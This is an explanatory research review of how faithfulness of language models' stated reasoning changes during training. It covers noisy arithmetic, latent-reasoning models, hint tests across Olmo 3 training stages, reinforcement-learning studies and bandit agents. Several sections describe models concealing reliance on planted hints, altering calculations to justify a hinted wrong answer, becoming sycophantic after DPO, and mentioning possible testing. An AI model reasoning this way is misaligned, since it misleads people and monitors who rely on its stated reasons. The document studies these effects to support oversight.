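The signal also does not always appear. When Wang and colleagues used five layers instead of three, the model passed through the stepwise and mixed phases so quickly that entropy no longer rose, although the model still ended up ignoring its steps. The rise returned when they made the arithmetic harder by using modulo 113. A model that is larger or learns faster could therefore change its method without this warning, at least on easy tasks.

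### How much noise it takes

With other noise levels, the models did not go through all four phases. When the prompt noise was 10% and the step noise only 1%, the model kept using the stepwise method, which is better for those data. When both were 10%, the model was still in the mixed phase when training ended after 62,500 training steps. Ideally, it would then have given each of two conflicting answers a probability of about 47%. It did not reach that split, and the researchers suspect it was stuck at a point where small changes to its weights brought little improvement.

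In a larger set of runs, they varied both kinds of noise and tested the finished models. For each level of prompt noise, there was a critical level of step noise below which the models almost always followed an edited step. They did so much less often as step noise rose past that level, and the drop was steep. At least when noise was low, the critical level was somewhat higher than the prompt noise, so models still used the written step even when the prompt was slightly more reliable.

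Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones. Calculating 18 − 19 from the step takes one operation, while calculating 2 × 9 − 19 from the prompt takes two. Models learned to use the step even with no noise, when either route would have given perfect answers. They also did so when the researchers reversed the order of the two expressions, so position does not explain the preference. When the prompt needed three operations instead of two, it took more errors in the steps before models stopped using them.

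Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to think about the threshold. They treat learning as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = complexity of the rule + N × average cost of its errors

A more complicated rule is worth learning only when its better predictions, added up over all N training examples, outweigh the extra complexity. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the idealised losses above imply that switching from the step to the prompt reduces the loss by about 0.68 per example. If the step noise were 2% instead of 10%, the reduction would be about 0.09, and the switch would need nearly eight times as much data to be worthwhile.

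Marty and colleagues tested this idea on pictures of coloured digits, not on written reasoning. Their theory is about the amount of data, whereas Wang and colleagues' main models all had the same two million chains. The theory gives a reason to expect a threshold but doesn't predict where it will be. It also explains why simplicity bias can either encourage or discourage shortcuts. People usually associate this bias with shortcuts, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it. Here the simple solution is the honest one, which uses the written step, so the same bias favours it.

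Chance also affects the results. The researchers repeated the experiment on three training sets generated the same way but with different random seeds. The phases began at different times, and some runs with the same noise levels ended in different phases. A single run is therefore weak evidence about when, or whether, a model will stop using its reasoning steps.

In the final phase, the model has learned to rely on the prompt over its written step, because the training data contained ten times as many errors in the steps as in the prompts. This phase is therefore not a failure to learn. The model's written step is unfaithful because training taught it to write unreliable steps and rewarded it for disregarding them.

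### Steps that nobody can read

The second set of experiments, in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, concerns models whose intermediate steps are not text. Without stated reasoning, these models cannot produce a mismatch in the strict sense. They are still a useful comparison because they begin by writing out their steps, so the researchers could test what happened as those written steps disappeared.

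*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called COCONUT. A language model normally uses its last hidden state, a long list of numbers, to choose a token, and only that token becomes the next input. COCONUT feeds the hidden state itself back in instead. Training starts with ordinary written steps. In the paper's experiments, one more written step was replaced with a hidden one every five epochs (passes through the training data), until the model had six hidden steps. Once a written step was replaced, the model no longer had a target for it. The hidden steps were trained only on whether they helped the model predict the text that followed.

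The main test was ProsQA, a set of puzzles about chains of categories. In an invented example, every bod is a lim, every lim is a sark and every sark is a tor, with many other sentences that lead elsewhere. The question is whether a bod is a tor or a fen. Hao and colleagues created ProsQA and found that COCONUT did better on it than a model that wrote out its steps. They argued that a hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can search many paths in parallel.

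To test whether a model follows the path, the researchers changed one sentence in each puzzle. In the example, changing "every sark is a tor" to "every sark is a fen" would change the right answer from tor to fen. A search program confirmed that the old answer no longer followed and the new one did. Such a change existed for 405 of the 500 test puzzles. In the other 95, a second path still led to the old answer after any single change.

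Their measure, which they call counterfactual responsiveness, is

responsiveness = puzzles answered correctly both before and after the edit ÷ puzzles answered correctly before it

Between epochs 11 and 20, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The published counts show this change over a longer period.

| Epoch | Hidden steps | Accuracy on original puzzles | Responsiveness |
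|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 54% | 79% |
| 15 | 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 16 | 3 | 84% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 91% | 28% |
| 30 | 5 | 97% | 20% |
| 48 | 6 | 97% | 17% |

By epoch 48, the model still gave the old answer to 326 of the 405 edited puzzles after getting the original right. On 345 of the puzzles, the researchers also made a change that left the answer the same. Accuracy on those was 97%, compared with 21% when the change reversed the answer, so the model was not simply confused by edits. Guessing between two options would get about half right, so 21% means that the model usually stuck to the old answer. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignored every edit would also get those puzzles right.

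Two comparison models help explain how a model can do so well without following the path. One wrote out all its steps and reached 76% accuracy with 73% responsiveness. The other learned to answer immediately, without any steps, and reached 80% accuracy with 0.3% responsiveness. ProsQA must therefore contain other clues to the answer that a model can learn to use without tracing any chain, so accuracy on this task is poor evidence for the parallel search that Hao and colleagues proposed.

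*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by making models trained to use hidden steps answer with fewer or none. On ProsQA, accuracy hardly changed for most methods, including COCONUT. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) planted the clue deliberately, using questions that require combining facts from several passages. The planted clue accounted for about 20% of the model's errors after the first epoch, when the model was still writing its steps, and for nearly all of them once hidden steps were introduced.

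### Did the hidden steps ever matter?

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* also tested replacing the hidden states with random numbers of the same overall size. At epoch 6 this changed 13.9% of the COCONUT model's answers. By epoch 48 it changed none, so the hidden steps had become almost irrelevant to the final answer.

But the two declines happened at slightly different times. Between epochs 15 and 16, responsiveness dropped by 31 percentage points, while the share of answers that random numbers changed fell only from 6.5% to 6.2%. In another check, the researchers gave the model the hidden states from the edited version of a puzzle while it answered the original, or the reverse. Replacing all the hidden states changed two of 2,430 answers. That test included epoch 15, when the model still followed most of the edits.

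The responsiveness most likely came from the remaining written steps. At epoch 15, a model solving a three-step puzzle used two hidden steps and then wrote the third. At epoch 16, it wrote nothing before answering. Responsiveness then fell most on three-step puzzles and less on longer ones, which still had some written steps. The model also has access to the question, so the transplant doesn't prove that the hidden states contained nothing useful.

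The other method was unresponsive from the start. *CODI* (2025) describes a way to train one model as both a teacher that writes out its steps and a student that uses hidden ones. Training pushes the student's internal state at one key token to resemble the teacher's. On ProsQA, CODI's responsiveness was zero after the first epoch, stayed below 1% up to epoch 18 and was 3.8% at the checkpoint with the best validation score. A test of the finished models would have found both unresponsive, but would not have shown that one of them had once followed most of the edits.

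Both patterns also appeared in a larger model with about a billion weights. In two more runs of the smaller COCONUT model with different random seeds, responsiveness also fell at epoch 16, by 45 and 39 points. The researchers ran CODI only once at each size and had to adapt the method to ProsQA themselves.

### A test of what caused the loss

Responsiveness fell when a written step disappeared, but the model had also trained for longer by then. To separate the two effects, the researchers went back to epoch 15 and trained for six more epochs with two hidden steps before adding the third. Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69% during those epochs, then fell from 65% to 44% in the first epoch with three hidden steps. Delaying the third hidden step also delayed the drop, so longer training alone did not cause it.

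This is better evidence of cause than the arithmetic study's account of a single run, and it suggested a remedy. When COCONUT replaces a written step, the model no longer has a target for that step. The researchers restored a target by training each hidden state to predict the first token of the category that the missing step would have reached (in the invented example, "lim", then "sark", then "tor"). They also tried replay, in which about 30% of the training examples kept at least one more step in writing. They started these runs from epoch 5, before any steps were hidden.

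| Training | Accuracy, all steps hidden | Responsiveness, all steps hidden | Responsiveness, two hidden steps and the rest written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Targets for hidden steps | 96% | 30% | 27% |
| Replay of written steps | 92% | 9% | 53% |
| Both | 96% | 28% | 56% |

The targets tripled responsiveness without reducing accuracy, but the resulting 30% is still far below the 73% for the model that wrote everything out. Replay helped only when the model could write some of its steps, and accuracy in that condition was 84%, compared with 90% for the standard model. So the replay model could still follow a written path, but this didn't help when the whole path was hidden.

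Cui and colleagues' comparison of methods supports the same explanation. CoLaR, which trains hidden states to match compressed versions of the written steps, was the only method that clearly depended on its hidden states. Without hidden steps, its accuracy on ProsQA fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Cui and colleagues also found that the more closely training controlled the hidden states, the less they could represent several possibilities at once.

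### The same problems in two formats

The influence of hidden steps does not always decline, even within one method. The researchers trained two COCONUT models on the same grade-school maths problems. One had to produce the numerical answer, and the other chose between the right number and a wrong one. They then replaced all the hidden states with random numbers, as before.

| Format | Answers changed at epoch 4 | Answers changed at epoch 25 |
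|---|---|---|
| Produce the number | 64% | 87% |
| Choose between two numbers | 32% | 10% |

As training went on, the hidden steps came to have more influence on open answers but less on choices between two options. Part of the difference in level is unsurprising, because a small disturbance can turn 18 into 19 but may not change a choice between A and B. That doesn't explain why the trends are opposite. A more plausible reason is that a model can often choose between two numbers without working out the answer, for example by ruling out one that is unreasonably large, and that it gets better at this with training. It has fewer ways to avoid the calculation when it has to produce the number itself.

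The accuracy scores fit this too. With two answer options, COCONUT was more accurate than a model that wrote out its steps (87% against 83%), but with open answers it was less accurate (36% against 45%). The comparison suggests that format has an effect but cannot isolate it, because there was only one run of each kind and the two models differed in starting weights as well as answer format.

### What decides the direction

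The two sets of experiments measure different things. A wrong written step followed by a right answer is visible in a single response, while loss of responsiveness shows up only when the researcher edits the question and asks again. Still, both changes marked a switch from one method to another, and in both the new method gave better answers while making less use of the steps. A researcher who knew only that the gap had changed could tell that the model was learning something, but not whether it was learning to reason or to answer without reasoning.

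In the equivalence studies, the gap closed because children came to express the correct procedure in both speech and gesture. Training pushed the comparing and sorting models toward similar agreement, since it scored every token and the traces in the training data were always correct. In the noisy arithmetic, training also scored the steps, but one in ten was wrong, so relying on them lowered accuracy. COCONUT stopped scoring the steps as it hid them. Longer training made the models better at whatever lowered their loss, which included agreement between trace and answer only for the comparing and sorting models.

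Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning steps either, so we would expect mixed results. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found them in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning trace short at successive points and measured how much each cut changed the probability of its final answer. If an early cut makes no difference, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the rest of the trace. During training on 40 kinds of puzzle, the trace became less important to the answer on 19 of them. On puzzles where the trace ended up neither important to the answer nor clear enough for another model to use, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

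Yu and colleagues could also reverse the trend. Adding a reward for traces that affected the answer made the traces matter more, with similar accuracy. A little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also made them matter more. On eight kinds of puzzle where the trace had stopped mattering, fine-tuning on 64 worked examples first raised the researchers' measure of the trace's importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4 by the end of training.

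A model can also skip its steps only if it has some other way to get the answer. A small network can do two operations modulo 97 at once, and ProsQA contains unintended clues. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, chose a task without such a shortcut. Four letters are in four boxes, and the model reads a list of swaps and writes down the new arrangement after each one. Without writing these steps, even models with 14 billion weights did no better than chance on four or more swaps.

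Xin then replaced one arrangement in the model's own steps with a wrong one. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models carried the error through to the answer 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest did so 97% to 100% of the time. Small models often lose track of the boxes anyway, which explains part of the difference, but the trend remained among the more capable models when Xin counted only problems on which the steps had been right before the edit. Among Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights, the versions before and after post-training differed by at most 3 percentage points on that measure.

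These models differed widely in ability, not in how much they had trained on the same task, so the result doesn't show what happens to one model over time. Xin tried to test this with eight checkpoints of OLMo 2, but none tracked the swaps well enough for the test to be very informative.

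## How do stated reasons change during the training of large language models?

Researchers can test a small network every thousand steps of its training, but for a large language model they often have only the finished version or one checkpoint from each stage. Several groups have still compared what models write before and after different kinds of training, and their results differ. With reinforcement learning, faithfulness rises in some studies, falls in some and hardly changes in others.

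### A planted answer at four stages

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave the same hint test to four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the pretrained base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each version produced 20 responses to each of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options. Every prompt included invented metadata that listed a wrong option as the answer, next to a success rate of 0.73.

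When a model chose the planted option, a second model judged whether the trace referred to the planted answer or relied on it. If it did neither, the researchers counted the response as concealed. "Concealed" describes only the text and does not imply that the model meant to hide anything.

| Stage | Followed the hint | Concealed, among those that followed | Concealed traces that still name the metadata |
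|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 11% | 78% | – |
| SFT | 19% | 43% | 48% |
| DPO | 15% | 57% | 57% |
| RLVR | 10% | 51% | 76% |

Concealment was lowest after SFT and rose above one half after DPO. The small drop after RLVR could be due to chance. Results from a noisier test with 60 GPQA science questions changed in broadly the same directions.

The base model's score of 78% is weak evidence, as Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge. A pretrained model has learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, so the researchers showed it three worked solutions and had it continue with a fourth. The model gave an answer more than 99% of the time, but often without usable reasoning. In a separate write-up, Dhoot sorts the base model's concealed responses into three kinds. In 6%, there was no reasoning trace. In 9%, the reasoning came after the answer. The other 85% rambled for tens of thousands of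 characters, often repeating the question, without engaging with the metadata. All of these responses count as concealed because none credits the hint, but the score mostly reflects the base model's trouble with the format of a worked answer.

Much of the base model's "following" probably wasn't caused by the hint either. The model chose the planted option about 7% of the time without a hint and 11% with one, so in most of these responses it had no influence to admit. The largest change in the table, from 78% to 43%, is therefore the least reliable.

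### What changed after DPO

After SFT, the model often described the conflict openly in its traces. In about half of the responses that Dhoot examined at this stage, the model worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata pointed to a different one, and switched to that. In one response, it calculated C and then wrote "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why".

After DPO, this kind of open doubt disappeared. In 42% of the responses, the model changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered a step so that the calculation gave the planted answer. In 63%, it reinterpreted the question to make that answer fit, and in some responses it did both. Claude, Anthropic's model, estimated these shares, and Dhoot found the estimates consistent with a manual reading of the transcripts.

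The concealment rate rose after DPO mainly because responses that openly admitted following a hint became less common, while concealed following increased only slightly. Multiplying the two rates in the table suggests that concealed following made up about 8% of all responses after SFT, 9% after DPO and 5% after RLVR, while openly admitted following made up about 11%, 6% and 5%. These estimates are rough because the researchers adjusted the concealment rates for how often the model chose the planted option without a hint. RLVR made concealed following rarer, but the concealment rate barely changed because open following fell too.

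The results also depend on the scoring rule. After RLVR, about three quarters of the concealed traces mentioned the metadata, often by citing the success rate instead of the planted answer. A keyword search like Young's would probably count these as mentions. If any mention of the metadata were enough to pass, and if every trace that credited the hint also mentioned the metadata, about 78% of the responses that followed the hint would pass after SFT, 75% after DPO and 88% after RLVR. The effect of DPO would almost disappear, and the model would look most open after RLVR.

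Dhoot and colleagues also made each version answer without written steps. After subtracting how often the model chose the planted option anyway, the hint's effect was as follows:

| Stage | With written steps | Without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19 points | 30 points |
| DPO | 11 points | 9 points |
| RLVR | 7 points | 19 points |

Writing out the steps reduced the hint's effect after SFT and RLVR but not after DPO. Dhoot and colleagues attribute this to the DPO model's tendency to justify the hinted answer. The transcripts fit that explanation, but the DPO model was also the least affected by the hint when it answered immediately, so there was less for the reasoning to correct.

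Other research also suggests that DPO is an important stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophantic agreement, a tendency to go along with the user, in a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. It was lower when the DPO data contained only pairs judged by a GPT model, and higher when each pair simply contrasted a large model's response with a much smaller model's.

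Dhoot and colleagues deliberately excluded learning from their test by using only questions that all four versions could already answer in at least half of their attempts. A model that doesn't know the answer has a good reason to use a hint, so this restriction makes the hint results easier to interpret. However, the results don't show what happens while a model learns to answer a question. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 improved overall at each stage of post-training. Concealment rose after one of those stages and stayed about level after the next.

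### Following one model through reinforcement learning

Comparing two stages of training can miss changes between them. Three studies followed a model during reinforcement learning. One found a rise, another a fall, and the third no clear change.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports the rise. The researchers trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, with rewards based on the outcome. They expected a model that relied more on its written steps to mention hints more often. At first it did, and faithfulness rose from its starting level by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, even with much more training.

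If those gains cover the whole rise and are listed in the same order as the two tests, faithfulness started at about 17% and 14%. The increases were then about 11 and 6 percentage points, which is less impressive than the relative figures. Anthropic's summary doesn't include the number of checkpoints, so it is hard to tell how sudden the early rise was.

The model was presumably getting better at maths and coding at the time, but the hint tests used other questions, and Anthropic does not report accuracy on those questions alongside the faithfulness scores. The early rise in faithfulness could accompany a learning transition or just reflect a change in writing style. The gap between stated reasons and behaviour narrowed a little and then stayed wide, whereas in the comparing and sorting models it opened and then closed.

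In a second experiment, researchers planted hints to wrong answers and rewarded Anthropic's models for choosing those answers. The models learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of their reasoning traces. Often they wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. This is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on the reasons they gave.

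*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's reasoning matched its final answer less often as training progressed. The model answered questions about images, mostly about counting and spatial relations. It earned a reward of 1 for a right answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone. At successive checkpoints, a second model judged whether the conclusion of the reasoning trace matched the final answer. Zhao and colleagues call this match faithfulness, but note that it measures only consistency and does not show what caused the answer.

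Accuracy generally rose during training, while the share of responses with a correct trace that matched the answer generally fell. These quantities are close to A and F from the comparing and sorting experiments, so the gap G = A − F widened during training. Unlike the hint tests, this study measured accuracy and the gap on the same questions.

But a gap that keeps widening doesn't mark a particular transition. The random seed also sometimes affected the results more than the choice of training data did. The entropy of the model's answers fell steadily, without the temporary rise that Wang and colleagues saw when their small arithmetic models switched methods.

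Changing the reward helped to prevent the fall, so the fall was not an inevitable result of learning. When Zhao and colleagues gave credit for a right answer only if the trace was consistent with it, traces and answers diverged less. This worked less well when captions and trace openings, some correct and some misleading, were added to the training data. The model then tended to learn to follow the correct ones, a shortcut that earned the full reward.

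In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) found little change under standard methods. They trained a model to answer questions by combining facts from several documents, and to respond "I don't know" when a necessary document was missing. A second model checked whether each step in the trace used the required evidence. At the start, 51.4% of steps did, and this share did not meaningfully improve under GRPO, a widely used form of RLVR, although correct responses on test questions of the same kind rose from 59% to 79%.

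Gui and colleagues then gave supported steps more credit than unsupported ones during training, and also adjusted the reward for the final answer. The share of supported steps rose to 82.5%. Average correctness across three sets of questions was 82.4%, almost the same as the 82.8% under GRPO. The model could therefore learn to answer better without writing better-supported steps.

### Finished models with opposite results

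Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared finished models. In one test, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When this made a model switch its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base model. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

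The reasoning models' advantage depended on the cue. In another test, a black square marked the right answer in several examples and then marked an option that could be wrong in the real question. R1 described the square's influence 25% of the time, while non-reasoning models did so at most 3% of the time. But when the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", almost no model of either kind gave the question as its reason for switching answers.

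Part of the difference between R1 and V3 may come from what V3's own post-training discouraged, so comparing them does not show the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Chua and Evans suggest that the reward models used to train conventional chat models score the whole response and may penalise an admission that looks odd or confused. They had no access to the companies' reward models, so they used GPT-4o as a substitute, and it strongly preferred the responses that did not mention the cue. This fits the loss of open admissions in Olmo 3 after DPO, which also trains on comparisons between whole responses, but neither study isolates the cause.

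Han and colleagues found that faithfulness dropped when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning. Their test, RFEval, checks whether responses stay coherent and whether a flawed argument planted in the reasoning trace has any effect.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | 66% |
| SFT | 60% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning without SFT | 59% | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46% | 51% |

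The score dropped after reinforcement learning only in models that had gone through SFT first, not when reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. The released Olmo 3 models also go through DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning, so DPO may have caused some of the drop in that family.

A model's score on this test can also fall as it gains a useful skill. In the models Han and colleagues tested, most failures came from incoherence after the planted argument, rather than from the argument having no effect. One common form was a silent correction, in which the model reached the right answer without identifying the flaw. If reinforcement learning makes a model better at recovering from errors but not at describing the recovery, its score will fall. Han and colleagues attribute lower scores to the reward. When they applied an existing reward for reasoning steps to several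 models' responses, the incoherent responses scored slightly higher on average than the coherent ones (0.67 against 0.63).

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by deleting one sentence of the reasoning trace at a time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a deletion changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. For most general-purpose models, it did so less than 18% of the time. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but their argument is partly circular. They classed Grok-4 as lacking that training partly because its answers rarely depended on single steps, and its developer has not disclosed how it trained the model's reasoning mode.

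### Why the results disagree

One response can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a model alters a constant in its calculation so that the result matches a planted answer, as Olmo 3 sometimes did after DPO. The response fails a hint test because the model never credits the hint in its trace, but it passes a consistency check because the trace and the answer agree. If deleting the altered step would change the answer, the response also passes the deletion test that Basu and Chakraborty used. A training stage that made such responses more common could therefore lower faithfulness on the hint test and raise it on the deletion test.

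| Study | What counts as faithful | What it compares | Result with reinforcement learning | Did ability rise on the test questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhoot and colleagues | Trace credits the hint | Stages of one model | Little change after DPO | Not reported; all versions could already answer them |
| Anthropic | Trace mentions the hint | Points within one stage | Early rise, then level | Not reported |
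| Chua and Evans | Trace describes the cue's influence | Finished models | Higher | Not tested over training |
| Han and colleagues | Coherent, and responsive to a planted argument | Released versions | Lower when added to SFT | Not the purpose of the comparison |
| Zhao and colleagues | Trace and answer agree | Points within one stage | Lower | Yes |
| Gui and colleagues | Steps use the required evidence | Points within one stage | Little change | Yes |
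| Basu and Chakraborty | Deleting a step changes the answer | Finished models | Higher | Not tested over training |

Differences between models can affect results even when studies measure similar things. Yu and colleagues, whose puzzle experiments showed traces often losing importance during RLVR, also found that traces became less useful to another model on 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. Both measures improved during RLVR when supervised learning came first. Han and colleagues used a different test and saw a drop in models that had also started with supervised learning. The studies also differed in their examples, tasks and rewards, any of which could affect the direction of the change.

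Comparing stages is also difficult because the data and the training method change together. If concealment rises between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the cause could be the use of preferences, the particular pairs or something else about that stage. Some large models have closely spaced checkpoints from within a stage. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* used ten from the RLVR stage of Olmo 3.1 and found that the model's traces increasingly mentioned the possibility of being tested. A hint test on checkpoints like these could show whether concealment peaks and falls within the stage.

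### Were the models acquiring an ability?

Most of these studies did not check whether the model was improving on the relevant task, so the changes they found are effects of a training recipe, not evidence about learning transitions. Zhao and colleagues did show improvement, and the gap between answers and traces widened. Gui and colleagues also showed improvement, but the share of supported steps stayed about the same while correctness rose. Neither study compared the task with one on which the model had the same accuracy but was making no progress.

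A study of addition comes closer to separating what a model can do from what it writes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested the 7-billion-weight Instruct version of Olmo 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR, on problems with two-, four- or six-digit numbers. Addition is convenient because the intermediate information is known exactly, namely whether each column of digits produces a 1 to carry.

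Dalton trained probes to read these carries from the model's activations. The probes worked about equally well after SFT and after RLVR, so the information was already present at the earlier stage. The written traces did change. Dalton had all three checkpoints finish from traces written by each of them. Every checkpoint answered more accurately from the RLVR traces than from the others, and all three did about equally well from the same trace. Later training therefore seems to have improved how the model wrote its steps more than how it used them.

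This resembles the children whose gestures expressed an idea they could not yet put into words. But a probe can find information that the model does not use, and Dalton could not show that the model used this information. In one test, Dalton replaced part of the model's activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry. None of the 64 attempts produced the complete answer implied by the changed carry. A more elaborate method succeeded in 12.5% of cases after RLVR and 1.6% after SFT.

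Dalton also tested how much the trace mattered by blocking the model's access to parts of it. Blocking statements about carries disturbed later predictions more after DPO and RLVR than after SFT. But the DPO traces did not lead to comparable gains in accuracy, so a model can become more sensitive to its written steps without solving more problems.

The accuracy results also don't show a clear learning curve. Written steps raised the RLVR model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on problems it finished both with and without them. The other two checkpoints had no statistically significant gain, but the gains after SFT and after RLVR did not differ significantly either. The RLVR model also got stuck more often and didn't finish some of its traces, so its comparison covers 291 problems, while the SFT model's covers 383. Some of the hardest problems may therefore be missing from the RLVR results.

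## What does it mean when a model's reasoning is right and its action wrong?

In the studies of children, the better idea usually appeared in gesture before the child could put it into words. Language models often show the reverse, writing correct steps and then giving a wrong answer or taking a wrong action. The small models that never learned intersecting, for example, wrote correct lists and then picked the wrong entity. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) looked for both kinds of mismatch in agents, models that act step by step, here by operating a phone. Right reasoning with a wrong action was more common, even in the largest models tested.

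Researchers often call this the knowing-doing gap, though it is debatable whether a model that writes the right reasoning knows what to do. The mismatch could be a sign of learning if the reasoning reflects an ability that the model does not yet use when it acts, but it could last indefinitely if the model is only repeating something from its training text.

### A rule for choosing buttons

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with a bandit task. A player faces several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Another button may be better than the best one so far, but the player has to press it to find out.

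The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + α √(log t / n)

Here, t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of presses of this button, and α sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the player learns more about a button. An untried button has an infinite score, so UCB tries every button once before it compares them. This invented example shows the scores after 20 presses, with α = 1.

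| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 16 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| Red | 4 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| Blue | 0 | – | Infinite | Infinite |

A player who chose the button with the best average would press green. UCB presses blue. Without a blue button, it would press red, because red's average, though lower than green's, is much less certain.

Schmied and colleagues use "greedy" more narrowly. They call an action greedy if it has the highest score among the buttons already tried (red in this example), and optimal if it has the highest score overall (blue). An action that fits both definitions counts as optimal, so greedy actions can occur only while at least one button is untried.

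### Right scores, wrong button

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024, to write down the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 button presses each. A trace counted as correct if the button that scored highest in the model's calculation also had the highest actual UCB score. The table gives the share of all decisions in each category.

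| | Optimal action | Greedy action | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace right** | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| **Trace wrong** | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The paper reports that 87% of traces were correct, although the top row adds up to 90%. It also reports that when the trace was correct, the model chose the greedy action 58% of the time and the optimal one 21% of the time, but those are shares of all decisions. Among decisions with a correct trace, the shares are 64% and 24%.

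This is a large gap, but the greedy choices are not independent mistakes. If a model stops exploring after ten presses with some buttons untried, each of the next 40 presses can count as greedy. Something like this seems to have happened, because in a related test with ten buttons, the model had tried only about 6.5 on average by the end and explored very little after the tenth press. When the researchers made models try every button once before choosing freely, the models' results improved sharply. The problem may therefore be specific to exploration rather than a general failure to act on written reasoning.

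One published response shows how the mismatch can arise. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times, and had not tried the other buttons. It gave the untried buttons infinite scores and noted "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The action matches this conclusion, but the conclusion contradicts the scores, which favour an untried button. A test that compared only the conclusion with the action would therefore find no mismatch.

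The same response shows how little a trace has to get right to count as correct. The model wrote that green's average reward was 0.92, when it was 0.79, and gave blue a score of 1.17, when its own formula gives about 1.58. These errors didn't matter, because an untried button has an infinite score whatever the other scores are. While a button is untried, the model mainly has to notice it and remember this rule. The 87% is therefore weak evidence that the model could do the whole calculation.

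The model chose optimally more often after correct traces (24%) than after wrong ones (about 6%), although some game histories may have made both the calculation and the choice harder. The researchers got similar results with stronger instructions, including explicit hints that a button with an infinite score is always the better choice, so unclear instructions are unlikely to explain the gap between the model's reasoning and its actions.

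### Does reinforcement learning narrow the gap?

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they did not measure the gap after training. In the first version of their paper, released in 2025, they trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 (with about 2 and 9 billion weights) but measured the gap only in the 27B version, which they had not trained. They did the same in the 2026 version, where they explain that the smaller models struggled to calculate the scores and put them in the required format.

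For the trained models, the evidence is how much they explored and their regret, which is the reward lost compared with always pressing the best button. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12% after 30,000 training updates, though it was below its starting level after 10,000. If the researchers had compared traces and actions at those checkpoints, they could have tested whether the gap between them changed as the model's behaviour did.

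More exploration doesn't show that a model is acting on its reasoning, because its choices may just have become more varied. In another test, the researchers gave the 2B model game histories that repeated one button up to ten times. After training, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. But it also chose buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best tried so far 35% of the time, up from 8%.

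Regret is an even less direct measure. Training reduced it for the 2B model. According to the main text, training also reduced it for the 9B model, but according to the appendix to the 2026 version, the untrained model did better in the same comparison. The researchers suggest that extra exploration may lose more reward than it gains within 50 presses. With 20 buttons, the untrained 9B and 27B models had less regret than UCB, which must use its first 20 presses to try each button once.

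A greedy choice can be wrong according to the UCB rule and still get more reward in a short game. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) found that models trained to imitate UCB learned to outperform it by relying more on options that had already given high rewards. A model's regret could therefore fall while the gap widens between the rule it writes down and what it does.

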